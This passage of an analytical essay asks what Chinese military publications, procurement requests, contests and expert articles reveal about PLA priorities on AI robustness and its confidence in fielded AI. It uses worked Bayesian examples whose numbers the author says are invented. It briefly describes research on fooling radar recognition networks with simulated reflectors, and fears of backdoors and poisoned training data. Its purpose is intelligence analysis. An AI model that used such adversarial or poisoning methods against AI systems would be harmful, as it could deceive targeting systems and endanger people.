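| Deepfake detection, with four models and three benchmark datasets | 2023–2024 requests | Partly; the benchmarks would test the detectors |
| Technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter | 2023–2024 requests | Yes, under a broad definition |
| Recognition of camouflaged people | 2023–2024 requests | Yes, under a broad definition |
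| Algorithms to counteract enemy jamming | 2023–2024 requests | Usually not; the AI protects a radio link and nobody asks how to protect the AI |
| AI tools to detect cyber backdoors | 2023–2024 requests | Probably not; these seem to be backdoors in networks, not in AI models |

Neither study describes a tender for robustness strictly defined, meaning hardening an AI model against adversarial examples or data poisoning. A broader definition would include at least three tenders in the newer study for recognition despite clutter, disguise or spoofing. The clearest purchase of verification work is in a third dataset, where McFaul and colleagues found a contract for verifying deep reinforcement learning at Beijing Jiaotong University.

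The drone contract shows how coding can leave out testing. The contract's title, as translated in the study, is about "key test technology" for the drone. Elsewhere, Fedasiuk and colleagues describe what appears to be the same $160,000 contract as one to develop the drone, and they list it under electronic warfare.

An ordinary purchase may also include robustness requirements without naming them. One request in the newer study was for cameras that could identify a person from a face turned 60 degrees, with accuracy of up to 97 percent. Another was for face recognition that works on people wearing masks. Because researchers write whole papers on robustness while procurement officers put it in a line of the specification, counting tender titles makes it look rarer than counting papers does.

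If buyers asked for robustness as often as researchers write about it, at the rate of 3 in 1,000 from CSET's clusters, the older sample of 343 contracts would contain about one robustness contract. The chance of finding none would be about 36 percent (e^−1.03), so even a confirmed zero would be very weak evidence that the PLA bought less of this work than its researchers wrote about. At the 2 percent rate from ETO's adversarial machine-learning data, the expected number would be about seven, and a zero would be strong evidence.

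The newer dataset is large enough to give an answer at either rate, since about 27 of the 9,000 requests should concern robustness at the lower rate and 180 at the higher one. Outsiders can't do the count because the requests are no longer online and CSET omits references to individual documents, which it considers too sensitive, though CSET invites questions about its sources. For the 2020 data, CSET has put the raw contract awards on GitHub, where anyone who reads Chinese could search them for 鲁棒, 对抗样本 and 测试 in an afternoon.

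### Competitions, grants, patents and standards

Besides papers and tenders, competitions are perhaps the most revealing evidence of PLA priorities, because the organizer must specify what entrants have to achieve. The Rocket Force's 2020 contest for recognizing images in cluttered scenes was worth $1.1 million, more than four times the average public AI contract that year. Its subject fits the Rocket Force's papers on missile guidance. When a service's contest and papers match like this, the interest is probably the service's own. A contest on a subject with few PLA papers would suggest that the PLA wants something its researchers can't supply, or that they do the work in secret.

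Grant guidelines show what a funder asked for before the papers were written. The NSFC, which funds much of the published NUDT work in the sample, issues guidelines every year. If the NSFC called for research on trustworthy AI and PLA papers on robustness increased two or three years later, the funding would be a likely cause. But the NSFC is a civilian body, so the priority would be the state's and not necessarily the PLA's. Topics listed by the PLA's own equipment pre-research programs (装备预研) would be better evidence of the PLA's priorities, where they are public. If PLA papers increased on a topic that no public funder had asked for, the cause could be personal interest or a classified program, and the papers alone would not show which.

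Patents are one way to check whether anyone intends to use a method. A laboratory that both publishes and patents a defense for radar networks may have a product in mind. But Chinese universities have rewarded patents much as they have rewarded papers, so a laboratory may do both for the rewards. Patents without matching papers are more interesting because they suggest applied work that the laboratory didn't want to explain at length. China handles defense patents separately and keeps them secret, so a lack of public patents on hardening missile seekers is almost no evidence that the work isn't being done.

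Military standards (GJB, 国家军用标准) would be the strongest evidence of the four. A GJB requiring every supplier to test recognition software against deceptive inputs would oblige suppliers to spend money on robustness. Two of the NUDT surveys in the sample cover how to measure robustness, which is the kind of groundwork such a standard needs. If a GJB on testing AI cited the same measures, the surveys would have been an early sign of policy. Many GJBs are not public, and standards take years to write, so not finding one doesn't show that the PLA is uninterested.

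### How strong an inference the evidence allows

The safest inference from publication counts is that the research exists. Secrecy, career incentives and research trends can distort the number of papers, but they can't create a research program where there is none. PLA researchers, especially at NUDT, have studied for several years how to deceive radar recognition systems and how to protect them, so it is wrong to claim that the PLA ignores the problem.

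The claim that AI in general is a high priority is also well supported, because papers, purchases and official statements all point to it and have different weaknesses. Researchers might write AI papers to get promoted, but procurement officers don't have that incentive, and companies can't inflate the number of requests that the PLA publishes. It is hard to think of one error that would bias all three in the same direction.

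Robustness has no such support from several sides. The papers show activity, the tenders show a few scattered requests, and the Rocket Force contest shows one service paying for recognition in clutter. Much of the published work would probably exist even if robustness were not a high priority for the PLA, given the incentives and the public data. A fair guess is that the evidence is about twice as likely if the PLA gives robustness high priority as if it doesn't. An analyst who began with no opinion, at even odds, would then move to two to one, or about 67 percent. That is enough to mention in a briefing but too weak to base plans on. A ratio of one and a half or three would also be defensible, but ten would be hard to justify without a standard, a budget line or a count of tenders.

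Claims about how the PLA ranks its priorities have even less support. The evidence cannot show whether the PLA puts robustness above or below drone swarms, or whether it cares more about defending its own AI than about attacking an enemy's. The 2020 contracts are weak evidence that it cares more about attack. They include plenty of equipment for jamming and blinding American sensors, and Fedasiuk and colleagues could not tell how the PLA planned to protect its own networks from similar attacks. But offensive equipment is sold as named products, while protection is often built into other systems, so public contracts would tend to show more attack than defense even if the PLA cared equally about both.

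## What publication counts show about confidence in fielded AI

An outsider could know that the PLA cares about robustness without knowing whether it trusts the AI in its equipment. Confidence also differs from quality, because officers can trust a bad system or refuse to use a good one.

Nobody has measured whether robustness research by PLA institutions is growing. If a count showed that the number of papers had doubled in five years, the growth could mean that the PLA distrusts its AI, that it is making its AI dependable, or that its academics are following a worldwide trend.

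### Distrust, repair or fashion

This research may reflect distrust of fielded AI, since engineers rarely spend years on a fault they consider harmless. Simulated reflectors easily fooled the networks in NUDT's 2022 experiments, and an officer who knew this would have good reason to doubt any radar that relied on such a network. The exercise at Zhurihe, where AI-assisted targeting fired on false targets, would be another reason for doubt.

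Papers on AI weaknesses may reflect efforts to repair systems, since people who build dependable machines also look for faults. Aircraft engineers have published on metal fatigue for decades, and their papers don't show that airlines distrust their aircraft. Some Chinese work does look like repair. The team in Shanghai that protected an aircraft-tracking radar measured how much processing time its defense added, which matters most to someone who expects to run it on a real radar. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 framework from the PLA's Army Research Institute for assessing how vulnerable the PLA's various AI systems are. Such assessments can help a military decide which systems to rely on.

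The growth may reflect research fashion, since nothing about it appears distinctively military. The number of Chinese English-language papers on adversarial machine learning grew slightly more slowly than the number of Chinese AI papers in general, and much of the PLA work in the sample used public American radar images and civilian grants. If fashion explains the growth, the researchers may have no experience with radars in service, and the papers are not evidence of either high or low PLA confidence in fielded AI.

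These explanations can all be partly true. The PLA could distrust its current radar and be fixing the next model while its doctoral students publish to earn citations. To compare the explanations, an analyst has to treat each in turn as the main cause of the growth.

### Why growth alone hardly separates them

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation after the analyst has seen the growth:

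P(explanation | growth) = P(explanation) × P(growth | explanation) / P(growth)

All the numbers in this example are invented. An analyst with no opinion gives each explanation a prior probability of one third. Growth is likely under all of them, so the analyst sets its likelihood at 0.8 under distrust, 0.8 under repair and 0.7 under fashion. P(growth) is the average of these, about 0.77. The posteriors are:

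- distrust: (1/3 × 0.8) / 0.77 ≈ 0.35
- repair: (1/3 × 0.8) / 0.77 ≈ 0.35
- fashion: (1/3 × 0.7) / 0.77 ≈ 0.30

No probability has changed by more than three percentage points. Growth is equally likely under distrust and repair, so an analyst who started out thinking distrust three times as likely as repair would still think so. A larger or more accurate count would not change this unless there were some reason to expect a worried military to publish more papers than one fixing its equipment.

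Other kinds of evidence would be better indicators of confidence in fielded AI than publication counts. The table starts from the posteriors above and adds one new observation at a time, again with invented likelihoods.

| New observation | Likelihood under distrust | Under repair | Under fashion | New posteriors (distrust, repair, fashion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenders for independent testing of AI in weapons | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 |
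| Rules restricting when units may rely on AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.57, 0.23, 0.20 |
| Larger orders after tests, with looser rules on use | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15, 0.59, 0.26 |

Tenders for independent testing would be strong evidence against the fashion explanation, since professors looking for publishable topics don't cause the PLA to hire a test laboratory. They would not distinguish distrust from repair, because a buyer orders tests both when it doubts a product and when it is about to approve one. Restrictions on use would help tell those two explanations apart. If the analyst saw both tenders and restrictions, and the two observations were independent under each explanation, the probability of distrust would rise to 0.67 and that of repair would fall to 0.27.

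The PLA might restrict an AI system for reasons other than distrust. It might require an operator to confirm every target because the software makes mistakes, but also because PLA lawyers insist or because the Communist Party wants people to control the use of force. If the probability of restrictions under distrust were 0.3 instead of 0.5, only a little higher than without distrust, the posterior probability of distrust would be 0.44 instead of 0.57.

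There is little public evidence of either kind. The verification contract at Beijing Jiaotong University is the closest thing to a testing tender, and one contract is weak evidence. Most of the limits on use that appear in public are proposals by individual authors.

### What Chinese experts write about their own AI

Reading the articles can reveal authors' reasoning, which a count can't. Bresnick searched CNKI for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired a term for AI with one for weapons, deterrence or strategic stability. He screened the results by title and abstract, kept 130 articles about military AI and read them all. His findings draw mainly on the 59 that discuss obstacles to developing or fielding the technology.

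Authors from the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59 papers, researchers in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics outside the PLA wrote 12. NUDT is the most frequent affiliation. Another common affiliation is an institute in Shanghai, almost certainly the one behind the radar defense, listed under a different English translation of its name. The institute therefore seems to publish both doubts about military AI and methods for improving it.

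Many of the doubts concern trust. The researchers describe current AI as suited only to narrow, well-defined tasks, and they worry that it will fail when battlefield conditions change. They expect untrustworthy systems to misjudge situations, hit civilians or friendly forces, and escalate crises. They also warn that soldiers who don't trust a system will use it badly or not at all. That warning is the closest this literature comes to describing confidence in fielded AI.

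Bresnick lists 20 examples of these concerns by type. Eight are about explainability (whether people can understand why a system gave its answer) and four are about predictability. Only two are about robustness, and one of those mentions adversarial examples. He chose the examples, so the proportions don't measure how often authors raised each concern. Still, they suggest that a better defense against adversarial examples would leave many of the doubts in place. For example, it wouldn't help a commander see why the software recommends a strike.

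Researchers also worry about data. Some at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data exists only on paper and that the PLA seldom digitizes it. Others pointed out that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, and that nobody can reliably label battle data when the enemy is practicing deception. Their proposed remedies include simulated data, partnerships with commercial data companies, and algorithms that learn from small samples.

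The authors fear that an enemy could break into PLA networks to contaminate training data or tamper with algorithms, and that the PLA might not know. One article by PLA-affiliated authors cites a 2011 cyberattack on American drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as evidence that even the most advanced militaries are vulnerable. Several authors also doubt the communication links that drones depend on, because an enemy can jam them and they often can't carry enough video.

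Wang and colleagues cover material published from January 2024 to mid-2025. They chose their 16 journals by snowballing, or using a few initial sources to find more. Most of the research concerned ways to find, track and strike targets faster. Researchers also complain of too little real-world data, especially underwater and in air combat, and of officers who don't understand AI well enough to question its advice. Some fear backdoors, or false signals and maps designed to deceive the PLA's systems. Others expect mistakes even without enemy involvement, such as when software keeps selecting the same kind of information for commanders, who then overlook the rest.

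The two studies seem to disagree about escalation. Most of the authors Bresnick cites think AI could destabilize relations between major powers, whereas Wang and colleagues found little on the subject and suggest that it may be a PLA blind spot. The choice of sources probably explains much of the gap. Bresnick searched for "deterrence" and "strategic stability", while most of the journals in the RAND study are about engineering. None of the seven journals that appear most often in Bresnick's sample is among RAND's 16. So the studies can't show that the PLA stopped worrying about escalation between 2022 and 2025.

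### Doubt alongside ambition

A military whose experts distrust AI may still be quick to use it. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) concluded that the PLA knows the dangers of AI well and is betting on it anyway. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, of which 132 discussed military AI. Many of them warned about weapons escaping human control, biased training data and accidental escalation. The writers still expected AI to transform warfare, partly because they thought new forms of war would make today's problems irrelevant. One compared these problems to the horse manure that piled up in London's streets until cars replaced carriages.

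The same pattern appears in the PLA's use of generative AI. According to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences warned in February 2024 that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. The researchers who issue such warnings rarely decide what the military buys, and Haver judges that about a year later the PLA very likely moved quickly to adopt models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

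### Why experts may overstate or understate the problems

Some authors stand to gain from describing a weakness. Bresnick cites an article by the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor-industry alliance, who wrote that Chinese sensors were far worse than the best foreign ones and that the state should therefore fund companies to improve them. Companies in his industry would receive the money, so he would have had a reason to write much the same article even if the gap had been small, though he may well be right about the sensors.

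Researchers have a milder version of the same incentive. In June 2024, a team from the Academy of Military Sciences and two civilian universities wrote that existing language models hallucinate too much to be used directly for intelligence work. In the same article, the team presented its own specialized model, built on Meta's Llama. Academic papers commonly open with a problem and then present a solution, so an analyst who collects only the openings will overestimate the military's problems.

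Bresnick's method also tends to overstate worry. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he counted an author's recommendation as evidence of a present weakness. That is reasonable, but an author may recommend better sensors for a military that already has good ones. The other 71 of his 130 articles contained no usable discussion of obstacles, so the 59 can show what doubters think but not how common doubt is. Some of the concerns, such as the difficulty of explaining a neural network's answers, apply to every military, so an author may have taken them from foreign literature without knowing anything about a particular Chinese system. Bresnick notes that the Pentagon has similar worries.

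Other pressures have the opposite effect. Authors censor themselves, the state can remove whole publications, and official newspapers have a message to promote. Haver warns that companies selling AI to the PLA probably exaggerate how well it works. Nobody knows how large any of these effects is, so an analyst can't assume that they cancel out. Expert doubts are only weak evidence of distrust, because a team still repairing its AI would express most of them too.

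### From a paper to a radar in service

The NUDT team trained a network on simulated reflectors and tested the method on images from a public database. Several things would have to happen before the method affected a radar operator's confidence.

1. **Prototype.** Engineers would have to retrain the network on images from a Chinese radar, fit it onto the radar's own processor and test it against real pieces of metal in a field.
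2. **Acceptance test.** The PLA would have to decide that the modified radar worked well enough to buy.
3. **Training.** Operators would have to learn when the software is likely to be wrong and what to do about it.
4. **Doctrine.** Commanders would need rules on whether they may fire at a target that only the software has identified.

Public evidence becomes scarce after the prototype stage. Procurement requests show what a unit wanted, but CSET points out that they don't show whether anyone delivered a workable system or whether the PLA adopted it. Award notices add a supplier and sometimes a price. State media occasionally show a prototype. Wang and colleagues cite a January 2026 television program in which NUDT researchers tested software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. A demonstration controlled by the university and the broadcaster doesn't show how well the software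 works under jamming.

A military would gain most of its justified confidence in fielded AI from acceptance testing, and outsiders see almost none of that testing. In February 2022, Xi Jinping signed regulations on testing and appraising military equipment. *China introduces equipment testing guidelines* (Grevatt) describes them as an effort to improve Chinese-made systems. A researcher at a Beijing military think tank told the South China Morning Post that their main purpose was to give the PLA, as the user, the final decision on new weapons. The regulations may have made tests stricter, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

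Even complaints about testing are hard to interpret. *Reflection on the digital transformation needs of equipment testing and appraisal* (Tang, 2024), signed from "32200 Troops", a PLA cover number, states that current testing can't meet the military's needs. The article concerns how equipment in general stands up to its environment, not AI, so it isn't direct evidence that acceptance tests for AI are weak. The same abstract also credits China with a relatively complete test system, and the author is arguing for modernizing their own field.

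There is more public evidence about training and doctrine, though most of it consists of proposals. Wang and colleagues describe calls for standard AI courses, a library of example cases, and temporary postings to civilian projects where officers could gain experience of working with AI. In *PLA Daily*, authors from an air defense brigade imagined software that assigns each target on a list to a weapon, much as an app sends orders to drivers, but a newspaper article about future tactics does not bind any unit. The public record therefore includes papers about methods and essays about future war, but little about the tests and training in between.

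The record also varies by subject. Wang and colleagues found units in several regions reporting that they use AI to manage warehouses and supplies. For speeding up combat decisions or coordinating groups of AI systems, they found only conceptual discussion, with no publicized results. Either the combat systems are less advanced or the PLA is more secretive about them. The RAND study doesn't show which, and the researchers could often read only the abstracts of the journal articles.

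It is unclear how often ideas from PLA journals reach operational use, or whether the journals give reliable early warning of new capabilities. Estimating fielded equipment from paper counts is therefore guesswork. If half of all methods survived each of the four steps from paper to equipment, about 6 in 100 would be fielded. If 30 percent survived each step, fewer than 1 in 100 would. Both survival rates are invented and neither is implausible, yet the results differ by a factor of nearly eight.

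A radar that entered service in 2026 was probably designed several years earlier, before most of the papers in the sample appeared. Research published now may affect confidence in the next generation of equipment, but outsiders can learn very little from it about the equipment that units already have.

### Two mistakes a foreign planner could make

A planner who treats published concerns about AI robustness as evidence of weakness might conclude that a few decoys will defeat Chinese radars. If the PLA has fixed the problem without publishing the fix, ships or aircraft that relied on the decoys will be exposed. Treating published technical skill as evidence of dependable equipment could instead lead a planner to leave behind cheap decoys that would have worked.

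An invented example shows how much certainty either choice requires. Let p be the probability that decoys fool the radar. Suppose that a backup such as a jammer costs 1 unit and works every time, and that losses from being detected cost 10. Relying on decoys alone is cheaper than adding the jammer only if the expected loss is below the jammer's cost:

10 × (1 − p) < 1, or p > 0.9

If there is no jammer and the decoys cost 1 unit, leaving them behind makes sense only if 10 × p < 1, or p < 0.1. The published research falls far short of that certainty, since the success rates Ruan and colleagues measured for a single attack varied widely with the network's design. At these costs, a planner relying only on the papers would carry both.

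A government deciding whether to spend billions on replacing its decoys would need better evidence than a captain deciding whether to load them. An analyst in Beijing could likewise misread the thousands of American articles on adversarial machine learning as evidence that the Pentagon either distrusts its AI or has nearly perfected it.

Both mistakes would be most dangerous in a crisis. If a Chinese missile hit a civilian ship, officials who believed the PLA's targeting AI was dependable would be inclined to see a deliberate attack, while those who believed it was unreliable might dismiss a deliberate attack as a malfunction.
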